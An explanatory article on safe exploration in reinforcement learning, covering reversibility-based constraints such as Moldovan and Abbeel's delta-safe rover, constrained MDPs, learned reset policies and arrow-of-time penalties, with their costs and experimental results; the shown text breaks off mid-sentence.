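# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: reversible actions, uncertainty thresholds and what they cost

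## How learning agents explore and why some mistakes are permanent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Because the agent isn't told which actions are correct, it has to try them, and outside a simulator some of those trials break equipment, injure people or leave the agent stuck in a state it cannot get out of. Safe exploration means meeting a safety requirement throughout this learning process, not only at the end. One approach is to allow only actions the agent can undo. Another is to allow only actions whose estimated risk, plus a margin for the agent's uncertainty, stays below a threshold. Either restriction can prevent the agent from discovering that a forbidden action was worth trying.

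The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each state and action. The agent knows its current state but does not initially know the transition probabilities or the rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding one that yields a lot of reward.

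"A lot" of reward can mean a high average per step or a high discounted sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The choice affects how much an early error matters. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, observe that under averaging an agent can recover from its "youthful mistakes", because the effect of a bad start on the average shrinks toward zero over time. Under discounting, the loss remains because early steps have the most weight. Recovery under averaging is still possible only if the agent can get out of the situation its mistakes led to.

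At each step, the agent can exploit what it has learned by taking the action that looks best, or explore by trying another action to see what happens. Too little exploration can leave it permanently with a mediocre policy, while too much wastes time on actions it already has reason to think are poor. In epsilon-greedy, a crude compromise, the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε.

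### An exploration bonus and the fine print of its guarantee

A more purposeful method rewards the agent, in its own planning, for going where it knows little. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is a clear example. The algorithm keeps a model of the environment and marks each state-action pair as known or unknown, starting with every pair unknown. The model assumes that an unknown pair always leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum possible reward, R_max, forever. The agent computes the best plan for the next T steps in this optimistic model and carries it out. Once the agent has tried a pair often enough for the observed frequencies to be reliable, the algorithm marks the pair as known, replaces the optimistic assumption with the data and plans again.

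In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) express the same idea by adding an exploration bonus ξ(s, a) to the ordinary reward. The agent maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ(r + ξ), where ξ is the maximum reward if the state-action pair is poorly known and zero otherwise.

The proof that R-max works relies on the lemma that, over any T steps, the agent's plan either earns within α of the best achievable average reward or has at least an α/R_max chance of trying an unknown state-action pair. The agent's optimistic model never undervalues anything, so if the plan earns less than the model predicted, the shortfall must come from trying an unknown pair. There are finitely many pairs and each needs finitely many tries, so exploration eventually ends. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that, with high probability, the agent comes close to the best return in a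 number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

Optimism steers the agent towards unknown state-action pairs without any check on whether they are dangerous. This is tolerable because the environment is assumed to be ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. (Theorists often use the word for a stricter condition, that this holds under every policy.) The opposite case is an environment with a trap, a state or set of states from which the agent cannot return and in which it cannot perform well.

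The R-max theorem still holds in environments with traps, but it guarantees very little there. Brafman and Tennenholtz score a policy by the average reward it guarantees from its worst starting state. In an ergodic environment, the choice of starting state doesn't matter because the best long-run average is the same from every state. If there is a trap, the worst starting state is inside it, so an agent that falls in on its first step and then does as well as it can there meets the standard. They argue that a learner without prior knowledge cannot guess which action avoids a bad state, and they call their results "primarily interesting" in the ergodic case. Kearns and Singh similarly weaken the guarantee for their own algorithm when the starting state matters, either by comparing against the worst starting state or by requiring only that the agent end up with a near-optimal policy for whatever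 state it is in by then.

### A rover that can fall into a pit

Moldovan and Abbeel built a small world in which the assumption fails. A rover moves on a grid of squares, each with a height from 1 to 5, drawn independently and with equal probability. It can try to move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally, but stays put if that square is more than one level higher. It can go down any drop. On entering a square, it sees the exact heights of the neighbouring squares but none beyond them.

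The rover can always move down, for example from a square of height 3 to a neighboring square of height 1. From there it can climb only to height 2, so it is permanently stuck if all eight surrounding squares have height 3 or more. Under these rules, a 40 by 40 grid contains about eight of these single-square pits on average, not counting larger basins made of several low squares.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested an adapted R-max explorer on grid maps, giving it a bonus proportional to the number of unseen squares a move would reveal. It greedily chose the moves that revealed the most and got stuck before seeing the whole map. In one grid, its third move ended the run. Another explorer moved only where it was likely enough to be able to return to its starting point, and it uncovered the entire map of a grid where the greedy explorer had got stuck.

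The same thing happened in a simulated 15,000-step run on real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and the ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater. It reduced the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy, against 7,680 for an explorer that had to keep a 98% chance of getting back. A trapped rover stops learning, so caution can improve exploration in an environment like this one. These small simulations used a hand-built model and do not show that the same holds elsewhere.

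### The problem as posed in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among a few research problems. An exploring agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well. A bad move in an Atari game loses some points, but one in the physical world may destroy the agent or trap it. They name epsilon-greedy and R-max as common methods that make no attempt to avoid such outcomes. Methods that explore more coherently, by following one unusual plan over many steps, could do even more harm, since a consistently bad plan can be worse than scattered random errors.

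Yet a little knowledge is often enough to avoid a dangerous action. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about them to pick the safer option. Engineers already use such knowledge to hard-code safeguards. For example, a helicopter that is learning to fly can carry a fixed routine that overrides its policy and gains altitude whenever it gets too near the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that designers are unlikely to foresee every way an agent running a power grid could fail. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, restated the problem as how to build agents that respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation.

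### What the agent must keep to, and when

The standard way to write down a safety requirement is the constrained MDP. It adds to the MDP a second signal, a cost c(s, a), and a budget d. With J_r(π) for the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) for its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the designer must then guess how heavily to weigh safety against reward. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large, and the designer cannot work out the right size from the safety requirement before running the algorithm.

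A limit on expected total cost guarantees little about any single run. With a budget of 1, a policy stays within the limit if it incurs no cost in 99 of every 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write the constraint, including a cap on the probability of *ever* entering an unsafe state and a requirement that the cost stay under a threshold at every step. Some of these constraints imply others. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of steps spent in one, so a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps also caps the probability of entry at 1%. But where there are traps, a cap on the probability of entry can still allow many expected unsafe steps, because a 1% chance of a 1,000-step stay amounts to 10 of them.

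When the constraint applies is a separate matter, and papers that use the phrase "safe reinforcement learning" differ on it:

- Safety after training binds only the final policy. The agent may crash a hundred times on the way, which is fine in a simulator. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describe many constrained-MDP algorithms as safe only once they have converged.

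- Safety on average during training limits the cost of everything the agent did while learning. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting this average, the cost rate, alongside the final policy's reward and its final constraint satisfaction. One irreparable crash in a million steps barely moves it.

- Safety at every step binds each action the agent takes while learning, in practice usually with high probability and not with certainty.

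Vignola and colleagues take an intermediate position, requiring the policy in every training episode to meet the expected-cost budget. This rules out policies with high expected costs early in training, but an unlucky run can still exceed the budget. For irreparable damage, the step-by-step requirement best addresses the concern, but it is also the hardest to meet.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

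An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot guarantee its own safety. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the reason the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Suppose two such environments are identical except that the actions are swapped. With no data, the agent picks the left-hand action with the same probability in both, so in at least one of them it has at least a 50% chance of picking the fatal action. Its first observation would show which action is fatal, but only after the choice has become permanent. Waiting does not help, because waiting is also an action and could be the fatal one.

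Theorists have often avoided this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, either because the environment is ergodic or because it is periodically reset. Plaut and colleagues think this assumption is unsuitable where stakes are high, because a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They object for the same reason to guarantees that compare an agent only with the best it could do from its current state, since an agent permanently stuck in a terrible state can still meet them.

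The alternative is to bring in knowledge from outside, and the literature uses roughly five kinds.

- A safe starting set: a region the designers know to be harmless. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the case of a quadcopter far above the ground, where even a bad manoeuvre leaves time for a rescue.

- Smoothness: similar states and actions have similar results, so experience of one bears on its neighbours. Vignola and colleagues combine a smoothness condition with a known bound on how far the real dynamics can depart from a prior model. Assumptions like these let an agent put confidence bounds, limits that hold with a stated probability, on actions it has never taken.

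- A simulator, or recorded data such as expert demonstrations. The agent makes its mistakes there, and the remaining danger is the mismatch with reality.

- A safe fallback policy, which the designers trust in advance to be safe, usually at the price of lower reward. A dive towards the ground is acceptable as long as the fallback can still pull out of it.

- A human who can answer questions or veto actions.

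The rover has some of this built in. It is programmed with the climbing rule and detects the neighbouring heights before it moves. Without both, its first step would be a Heaven-or-Hell choice.

### Four kinds of cost

The claim that safety reduces performance can refer to quite different losses. One is the final gap, the reward still missing after learning ends because the best policy was off limits or the agent never discovered it. Suppose the best site on the rover's map is in a basin, and the rover cannot see the only exit from the rim. If that site is worth 10 per step and the best permitted site is worth 7, a rover that must be sure of its way back loses 3 per step for as long as it operates, however well it learns everything else.

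Regret is the reward lost *during* learning compared with following the best allowed policy from the start, and extra learning time is the same loss counted in steps. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. The rover at the rim can have zero regret in this sense and still suffer the full final gap, which is why a paper's regret bound means little until one checks which policies it counts as allowed. (Plaut and colleagues measure regret against their human mentor instead, who need not be optimal.)

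The third drawback is added computation. On a 50 by 100 grid, Moldovan and Abbeel's method took 1.62 seconds to plan each step without a safety constraint, 5.86 seconds with a required return probability of 0.98, and 10.94 seconds with one of 0.90, so a looser requirement can take longer to compute. The absolute times reflect 2012 software, but the agent has to replan after every step, so the constraint slows it down each time.

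Safe exploration can also require human labour. A person can remove the rover's final gap by walking round the basin and reporting an exit. This takes an hour, which is worthwhile once but not ten thousand times. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent may need to take too many exploratory actions, or take them too quickly, for people to judge. Plaut and colleagues therefore count questions to the mentor separately from regret and require both to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent eventually needs to ask only rarely.

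## Reversibility defined as the probability of getting back

The rover that stayed out of the pits followed a plan only if the rover's chance of getting back was high enough. To make that rule exact, Moldovan and Abbeel had to decide where the rover must be able to return, when the return might begin, and how to count a route back that the rover only believes exists.

In the simplest version, from their 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel call a move from state s to state s′ safe if, on the map known so far, some policy is certain to lead from s′ back to s. The way back can differ from the way out, so a rover may drop off a ledge it can't climb if it already knows of a ramp round the side. A move that fails this test can pass later, once the rover has seen more of the map.

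Most machines can't meet a rule that requires certainty of getting back. There is always some small chance that a gust will break a helicopter, so under this rule it would never take off. The 2012 definition therefore replaces certainty with a probability.

### The definition

Suppose an operator can recall the agent, perhaps because fuel is running low. Until the recall, at time T, the agent follows an outbound policy π_o. Afterwards it follows a return policy π_r, whose only purpose is to reach a home state s₀. The agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities P, but it has a belief β, which is a probability distribution over the values they could have. Each possible P is in effect a possible world. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

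there is a return policy π_r such that E_β[ Pr(reach s₀ | P, π_o until T, then π_r) ] ≥ δ.

The agent's overall probability of getting home is the average of the probability of getting home in each possible world, weighted by how likely the agent thinks that world is. The designer chooses the safety level δ.

This average mixes two kinds of doubt. A return probability of 0.8 may describe a route that the agent knows well and that wrecks it one time in five. It may also describe a route that is either completely safe or completely blocked, when the agent is 80% sure it is safe. Both count the same, although the agent can improve its odds by looking first only when it doesn't know the route's condition.

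The definition also averages over the recall time. Moldovan and Abbeel describe safety as being able to return whenever the recall comes, but in their formula the recall time T is random. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the average wait is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99. A disaster planned for the distant future therefore hardly lowers the calculated safety. At this γ, a plan to jump into a pit at step 390 is still 0.98-safe, because the recall will come before then with 98% probability. This is less of a problem than it seems because the agent replans after every step and can postpone the jump indefinitely. The method also works with a fixed recall time.

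The definition does not limit how long the return may take. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant in which the agent must be able to return within a set number of steps. García and Fernández, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a related idea from Ryabko and Hutter, who call an environment value-stable if an agent that has taken k bad actions can get back to the best level of reward in a number of steps that grows more slowly than k. The survey also lists weaknesses of constrained methods in general, two of which apply here: someone must choose the threshold with little guidance, and the constraint does not prevent fatal outcomes in the short term. At δ = 0.98, the permitted 2% of failures can all happen the first time the agent explores.

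### Three simpler definitions that fail

Safety has to be a property of policies, because it depends on how often the agent does something as well as on what it does. A list of permitted states and actions would be much easier to use, but it can't account for repetition. Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample is a small MDP with two policies that start with the same action and pass through the same state B. One is safe at level 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action that can drop the agent into a state with no exit, so it eventually ends there with probability 1. State B is part of both a safe plan and a fatal one, so it can't be classed as simply permitted or forbidden. Similarly, if a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing, the agent completes one round trip with probability 0.98, but completes fifty with probability 0.37.

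Later researchers have nonetheless gone back to sets of safe states, and the objection does not apply in their settings. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that actions have fixed, known results and uses simple set operations to check that each new state is reachable and has a safe way back. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues) allows unknown results, but again without randomness, and counts a state as safe if the agent is certain it can get from there to a known safe set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) deals with random environments and also defines safe states by a guaranteed way back. If the return is certain, repeating the trip adds no risk, so a list of safe states is enough. The bridge problem arises only when designers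 accept a probability of return below 1.

The definition uses a single return policy for all possible worlds. Requiring only that each world have some way back could overstate the agent's chance of returning. Suppose the agent can go from its start to state B, and the way home from B runs through U in half of the possible worlds and through L in the other half. A return policy exists in every world, so the weaker test gives a probability of 1. But the agent cannot tell the worlds apart, and a wrong guess leaves it stranded, so its real chance is one half. This is the same problem as the Heaven-or-Hell choice, except that the agent faces it on the trip home. The definition can be too strict, though, because Moldovan and Abbeel's policies depend only on the current state. An agent that could look around on the way back and change its route might have a better chance of returning than the definition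 gives it.

The remaining shortcut is to average the possible worlds into one model and compute the return probability there. If a door is either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, with equal probability, then in the average model it opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps pushing eventually gets through with probability 1. In reality the probability is one half, because if the first push fails, all the others will too. Averaging treats a fixed but unknown fact as if it were redrawn at random at every step, which hides the risk that the agent can never get back.

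### Why an exact check is out of reach

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. This makes it at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. They prove it by translating one of those problems, 3SAT, into a question about whether an agent can get back.

A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three items. An item is a true-or-false variable or its negation, so a clause might be "A or not-B or C". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one item in every clause true. In the disguised version, home is a state D, and the agent travels from D to a state S and waits there for the recall. To get back to D, it has to pass through one state for each clause, choosing from three states that represent the clause's three items. It can leave the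 state it chooses only if that item is true. The agent does not know the truth values and treats every assignment as equally likely.

A route from S to D is open in some possible world exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. The agent's chance of getting home is therefore above zero if and only if the 3SAT problem has a solution. Any fast method for checking the safety of the trip would also solve 3SAT quickly.

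Two details limit what follows from the proof. First, the agent in this construction may stay at D, which is perfectly safe, so a safe policy always exists. The proof therefore shows that it is hard to tell whether a *given trip* is safe. Removing the option to stay at D, and fixing the recall one step after departure, repairs the theorem as stated. Second, the proof relies on distinguishing a probability of zero from a tiny one, since with n variables a single satisfying assignment may account for a probability of only 1 in 2ⁿ. This argument alone does not show that it is hard to estimate the return probability to the nearest percent.

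The problem is hard because the transition probabilities are uncertain. Moldovan and Abbeel noted in 2011 that it becomes an ordinary linear program if the agent knows them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same distinction for the general problem of finding one policy that does well on average over several models. If the models differ only in their rewards, averaging the rewards gives a single MDP that is easy to solve, but if the transitions differ, the problem is NP-hard. Most methods therefore compute approximate solutions, as Su and Petrik (2024) point out in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*.

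Planning for the worst possible world is no easier than planning for the average one. According to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026), finding the best worst-case policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete if the policy may use its whole history. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. If the policy may use only the current state and time, the paper still places the problem between NP and PSPACE.

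### A stricter condition that a computer can check

To get around this, Moldovan and Abbeel compute a lower bound on the probability of getting home and require that bound to be at least δ. Any policy that meets this requirement is δ-safe under the agent's belief, but some δ-safe policies don't meet it, so the agent can't use them.

They begin by rewriting the return probability as a reward. Imagine an MDP that pays 1 when the agent reaches s₀ and then ends. The expected total reward from state s is then the probability of ever getting home from s. Write v_P(s) for this probability in world P. The recall finds the agent in its t-th state S_t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the overall safety of a plan is

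E_β E_P[ Σ γᵗ (1 − γ) v_P(S_t) ],

which is a discounted sum of rewards like any other, except for the average over possible worlds in front.

To get rid of that average, they replace the unknown transition probabilities P with their mean p, the average model from the door example, and correct the reward at each step for the error this causes. The exact correction for action a in state s is

Σ_{s′} E_β[ (P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) · V_P(s′) ],

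where V_P(s′) is the value of the next state in world P. It is negative when the worlds in which the agent is more likely to end up in s′ are also the worlds in which s′ is a bad place to be. With the locked door, for example, the agent is left standing outside in just those worlds where standing outside is hopeless.

The exact correction is no easier to compute than the original problem, because V_P depends on everything that happens later. But V_P is a probability and has to lie between 0 and 1. The worst case is a next state that is worth nothing whenever it is likelier than average and worth 1 whenever it is less likely. This gives the penalty

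σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

The penalty is zero where the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative where it doesn't. It depends only on the agent's beliefs about that one state and action, so a program can compute it in advance and add it to the reward of an ordinary MDP. Moldovan and Abbeel apply it once to the trip home and once to the trip out. The constraint becomes

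E_p[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(S_t) + γ σ(S_t, A_t) ) ] ≥ δ,

where A_t is the action at step t, and v(s) is now the lower bound on the chance of getting home from s, computed in the average model with the penalties included.

### One uncertain step, worked through

In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grids, the rover could move east to a place with a promising view, but its way back crossed a square whose height it had not seen. Only one of the five equally likely heights would block the return, so the true chance of getting back was 0.8.

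The return step either always works or never does. For a step of this kind with probability q of being passable, the penalty comes to −2q(1 − q), and here σ = −2(0.8)(0.2) = −0.32. In the average model, the step succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the rover stays where it is and can try again. The bound therefore satisfies

v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32,

which gives v = 0.6. Without the penalty, the equation would be v = 0.8 + 0.2v, with the solution v = 1. That is the door fallacy, in which the rover expects to get up a blocked slope by trying often enough. With the penalty, the estimated risk of failure is 40% where the true risk is 20%.

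The exact correction in this example is −0.16, half of σ, which gives the right answer of 0.8. The penalty is twice as large because it also covers the possibility that home is worthless in the worlds where the step works, even though home is always worth 1.

For any q of at least one half, the same equation gives v = 2q − 1, so the bound doubles the risk of a single step of this kind. Consistent with this, Moldovan and Abbeel report that the rover did not move east at δ = 1 and did so only when they lowered δ to 0.6 or less. Accepting such a step at δ = 0.98 would require a return probability of about 99%. The overestimates of risk also add up along a route. Two independent steps with q = 0.9 have a true return probability of 0.81, but the bound gives 0.6.

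On the way out, the penalty can be even harsher, because it applies even to uncertain moves whose failure would do no harm. Suppose the plan includes a climb that has a 99% chance of success under the rover's model, and failure would leave the rover where it was. The penalty is −2(0.99)(0.01), or about −0.02, which uses up the entire allowance at δ = 0.98.

### Solving for the return, then for exploration

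The return policy appears in the constraint only through v, and a higher v can only make the constraint easier to meet. The agent can therefore find the best return policy first, without knowing where it will want to explore. Its full cycle is:

1. Take the current state as home, and update the belief with the latest observations.
2. Compute the exploration bonus ξ and the penalty σ for every state and action.
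3. Solve an ordinary MDP for the return policy with the highest v(s).
4. Solve a constrained MDP for the outbound policy that maximises the expected sum of γᵗ(r + ξ) while meeting the safety constraint.
5. Take one action and start again, until no bonus remains to collect.

Steps 3 and 4 are both linear programs, which standard software solves efficiently. The method accepts any exploration bonus, so it can add a safety constraint to R-max or any other explorer that uses bonuses.

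The best policy for a constrained MDP usually picks its actions partly at random. In the experiments this sometimes made the rover wander, so Moldovan and Abbeel had it take the action with the highest safety value among those the policy gave some probability. In their 2011 paper, the agent ignores exploration and maximises only safety if no policy meets the constraint.

The first line of the cycle weakens the guarantee by moving home along with the agent. δ therefore limits the risk that the agent can't return to its current position, but not the overall risk that it can't return to where it started. At δ = 1 this makes no difference, because every return is certain and the agent can retrace its steps to the start. At δ = 0.98, an agent that took the full 2% risk at every step would have less than a 50% chance of retracing 35 steps. The rover's real risk should be much lower because many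 of its moves are over ground it has already seen, but the theorem doesn't show how much lower.

### What the rover experiments found

Moldovan and Abbeel compared exploration methods on randomly generated grids, using the height and climbing rules of the pit example. They turned a varying fraction of the squares into impassable walls to control how far the terrain was from ergodic. They did 1,000 runs on 10 by 10 grids, 500 on 20 by 20, 100 on 30 by 30 and only 20 on 40 by 40. The comparison included the original R-max, their adapted version of it, and a third bonus method by Kolter and Ng, which behaves exactly like R-max in this world. Adding the safety constraint increased the fraction of the map that the rover uncovered.

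The Mars simulation was closer to a real use. Radio signals took 16.6 minutes, and at top speed a rover would cover about 20 metres before new instructions arrived, so it would have to judge for itself whether it could get back out of a crater. The simulated terrain was divided into squares 20 metres wide. The rover started with height estimates from satellite data and refined them with its own sensors, which were more accurate at close range. With γ = 0.999, the average wait for a recall was about 1,000 steps. Success was again measured by how much the entropy of the height map fell over 15,000 steps.

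| Safety constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 s |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| 0.98 in the average model, no penalty | as poor as with no constraint | 2.55 s |

A level of 1.0 was not possible on this terrain, presumably because noisy measurements can never completely rule out a bad slope. The last line of the table tests the door argument in practice. A rover that used the average model did no better than one with no safety constraint, although its calculated chance of getting back was 98%.

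The strictest constraint more than doubled what the rover learned, and the loosest multiplied it by eleven. Since having no constraint was worst, the best level must be between zero and 0.90, but three settings are too few to say where. δ = 0.70 was also probably safer than it sounds, given how much the bound overstates risk. The results cover one patch of Mars and include no measure of spread. They measure information gained, and there was no separate task reward that caution could reduce.

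Moldovan and Abbeel did not report results for an obvious baseline, a rover that never drives down a slope too steep for it to climb. Such a rover could undo each move by reversing it, and would need no linear programs. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the gain came from their more flexible rule and how much any cautious rover would have achieved.

Over 15,000 steps, planning at δ = 0.98 adds up to about 24 hours, compared with less than 7 hours without a constraint. Planning times varied considerably from step to step, particularly at δ = 0.90, where the standard deviation was 7 seconds. Moldovan and Abbeel considered the method almost as efficient as planning in a known MDP, but Turchetta and colleagues called solving a large linear program at every step demanding even for small state spaces.

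### When caution speeds up learning

The constraint helped on Mars because the unconstrained rover spent most of its run stuck in a crater. Whether caution helps elsewhere depends on the risk of getting stuck. Suppose a cautious explorer learns half as much per step as a bold one but never gets stuck, and that both have 15,000 steps. If the bold explorer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into a trap at each step, it gets about 1,000 useful steps on average, and the cautious one learns more than seven times as much. The two learn the same amount when the risk is about 1 in 9,400 per step. At lower risks the cautious explorer learns less than the bold one, and with no traps it learns half as much.

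The constraint is unnecessary in an ergodic environment, where every state can be reached from every other. If the agent knows how to get between them, every policy is δ-safe for every δ under the exact definition. But if the agent doesn't know that its environment is ergodic, the constraint can rule out harmless actions. For example, a rover may estimate that a harmless slope has a 20% chance of no return, which the bound raises to 40%. At δ = 0.98, the rover stays away unless it can find out more from a safe distance. If it can't, it permanently loses access to the slope, because it could only learn that the slope was harmless by going down it. Later methods try to reduce this loss by learning from experience which actions an agent can undo.

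## Learning from experience which actions can be undone

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover planned its way home with a model of the terrain. A robot arm that learns from camera images usually has no such model, so it must work out which actions it can undo using only a record of what it saw, what it did and what happened next. It can practise going back and see how often that works, look at the order in which things tend to happen, or ask a person.

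### A second policy that learns to reset

Robots usually learn in episodes, with a person resetting the robot and its surroundings after each attempt at the task. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to do the resetting. The forward policy receives the ordinary task reward, while the reset policy is rewarded for reaching states typical of the start of an episode, such as a running robot standing upright near its starting point. The two policies take turns, and each can learn from the other's experience.

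The reset policy doubles as a safety check. The method learns a Q-function for each policy, where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following that policy afterwards. When the forward policy proposes an action, the agent goes ahead only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

If Q_reset for an action is below the threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over at once. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, Q_reset is the probability that the reset will succeed, and the rule resembles the δ-safe condition but uses a learned estimate. In the simulated robot tasks, the reset reward was a score between 0 and 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, Q_reset could then be anything from 0 to nearly 100, so a threshold of 10 or 80 is not a probability of return.

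The rule depends on what the current reset policy can do. Early in training, that policy can't undo much, so the agent stays close to its starting point. The permitted region grows as the policy improves. If Q_reset were exact, the rule could only be too cautious, because a more skilful policy might return from states where the current one fails. But Q_reset is a neural network's estimate, and it can be far too high in states unlike any the agent has visited.

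Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of Q-functions, typically 20, each with a different random initialisation. The agent can be set to abort if any of the values is below Q_min, if their mean is, or only if all of them are. In a small gridworld, the agent explored efficiently only under the last rule, which is the most permissive. Under the other two, it failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. In the robot simulations, the choice of rule made little difference, but having an ensemble mattered. With a single Q-function, the agent failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many rescues.

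A person has to step in when the reset policy has failed N times in a row. The number of these manual resets is the paper's main measure of cost:

- In the gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.
- In the pushing task, where the arm can knock a puck out of its own reach, the agent eventually earned the same reward as standard training with half the manual resets, but learned somewhat more slowly.
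- A simulated "cheetah" running on top of a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a substantially higher reward. As with the rover on Mars, the unrestricted agent wasted much of its time stuck.

In the pushing task, allowing four attempts instead of one before calling for help reduced manual resets by a further factor of 2.5. It also lowered the reward by up to a quarter, because an agent in a position it can't recover from learns nothing while it keeps trying. All of these tests were in simulation, and the robot results are medians over at most five runs, excluding any run that didn't solve the task.

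The method also assumes that the agent can reset from at least one of the best states it can reach. This assumption rules out the worst kind of final gap. In one gridworld with two equally good goals, one of which trapped the agent, the reset policy steered the agent towards the other goal. If the trap had been the only goal, the same rule would have kept the agent from earning any reward.

Later work kept alternating between two directions. In *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024), for example, the agent switches direction once it is confident that it can reach its current goal. But Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, question whether learning to reset is sensible. A robot that can restore any scene already has much of the skill it is meant to learn, and gathering scattered objects can be harder than the original task.

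One system leaves the scene as it is and practises whichever task is currently possible, favouring those with low recent success rates. In one six-hour run, a real robot made 456 attempts and people had to restore the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. Across eight tasks, its success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. This saves labour, but the system doesn't check whether the robot can undo the result of a task when choosing it.

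### Reading reversibility from the order of events

People see whole vases turn into shards but hardly ever see shards turn into vases. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, used this asymmetry to detect irreversible steps without learning how to reverse anything. They trained a network to give each state a number h(s) that tends to rise as time passes. Training maximises the average of h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ) over recorded trajectories, with an extra term that stops h from growing without limit. Where the agent wanders back and forth, rises and falls cancel out and h stays flat. At an irreversible step it jumps. The agent's reward then becomes

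r − β · max(0, h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)),

where β sets the size of the penalty.

In a 7 by 7 grid with vases on about half the squares, the network's output, h, rose by roughly the same amount each time the agent broke a vase and stayed level in between, so it in effect counted broken vases. An agent trained with the penalty broke fewer vases but reached its goal less often. Part of that drop may have been unavoidable, since some layouts may have had no vase-free route to the goal.

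The network can respond to any irrelevant quantity that changes steadily in one direction. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the observations, h rose as the clock advanced as well as when vases broke.

The order of events also depends on who is acting. In a workshop that practises kintsugi, the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery, bowls regularly go from broken to whole. A network trained on recordings from that workshop could learn that broken bowls come before whole ones, and would then fail to flag dropping a bowl as irreversible. The researchers therefore collected their data with an agent that acted at random, since random movements are very unlikely to mend a bowl. But a random agent makes little progress in a complicated environment.

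### A bound that links order to reversibility

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, gave this idea a theoretical basis. They define the degree of reversibility of an action a in state s as

φ(s, a) = sup_π Pr(the agent returns to s | it takes a in s, then follows π),

where sup_π means the highest probability that any policy can achieve or approach. An action is reversible if φ = 1. Unlike the δ-safe condition, this definition concerns a return to the state the agent has just left, and it uses the environment's true probabilities instead of the agent's beliefs.

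Computing φ means searching for the best way back. It is much easier to estimate precedence. Take a trajectory of policy π that contains both s and s′, and pick one visit to each at random. ψ_π(s, s′) is the probability that the visit to s′ comes later. It is 1 if s always comes first and one half if neither order is more common. The empirical reversibility of an action is then

φ̄_π(s, a) = E[ψ_π(s′, s)],

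averaged over the states s′ that the action can lead to. It measures how often the agent is in s *after* being in s′. The main theorem is

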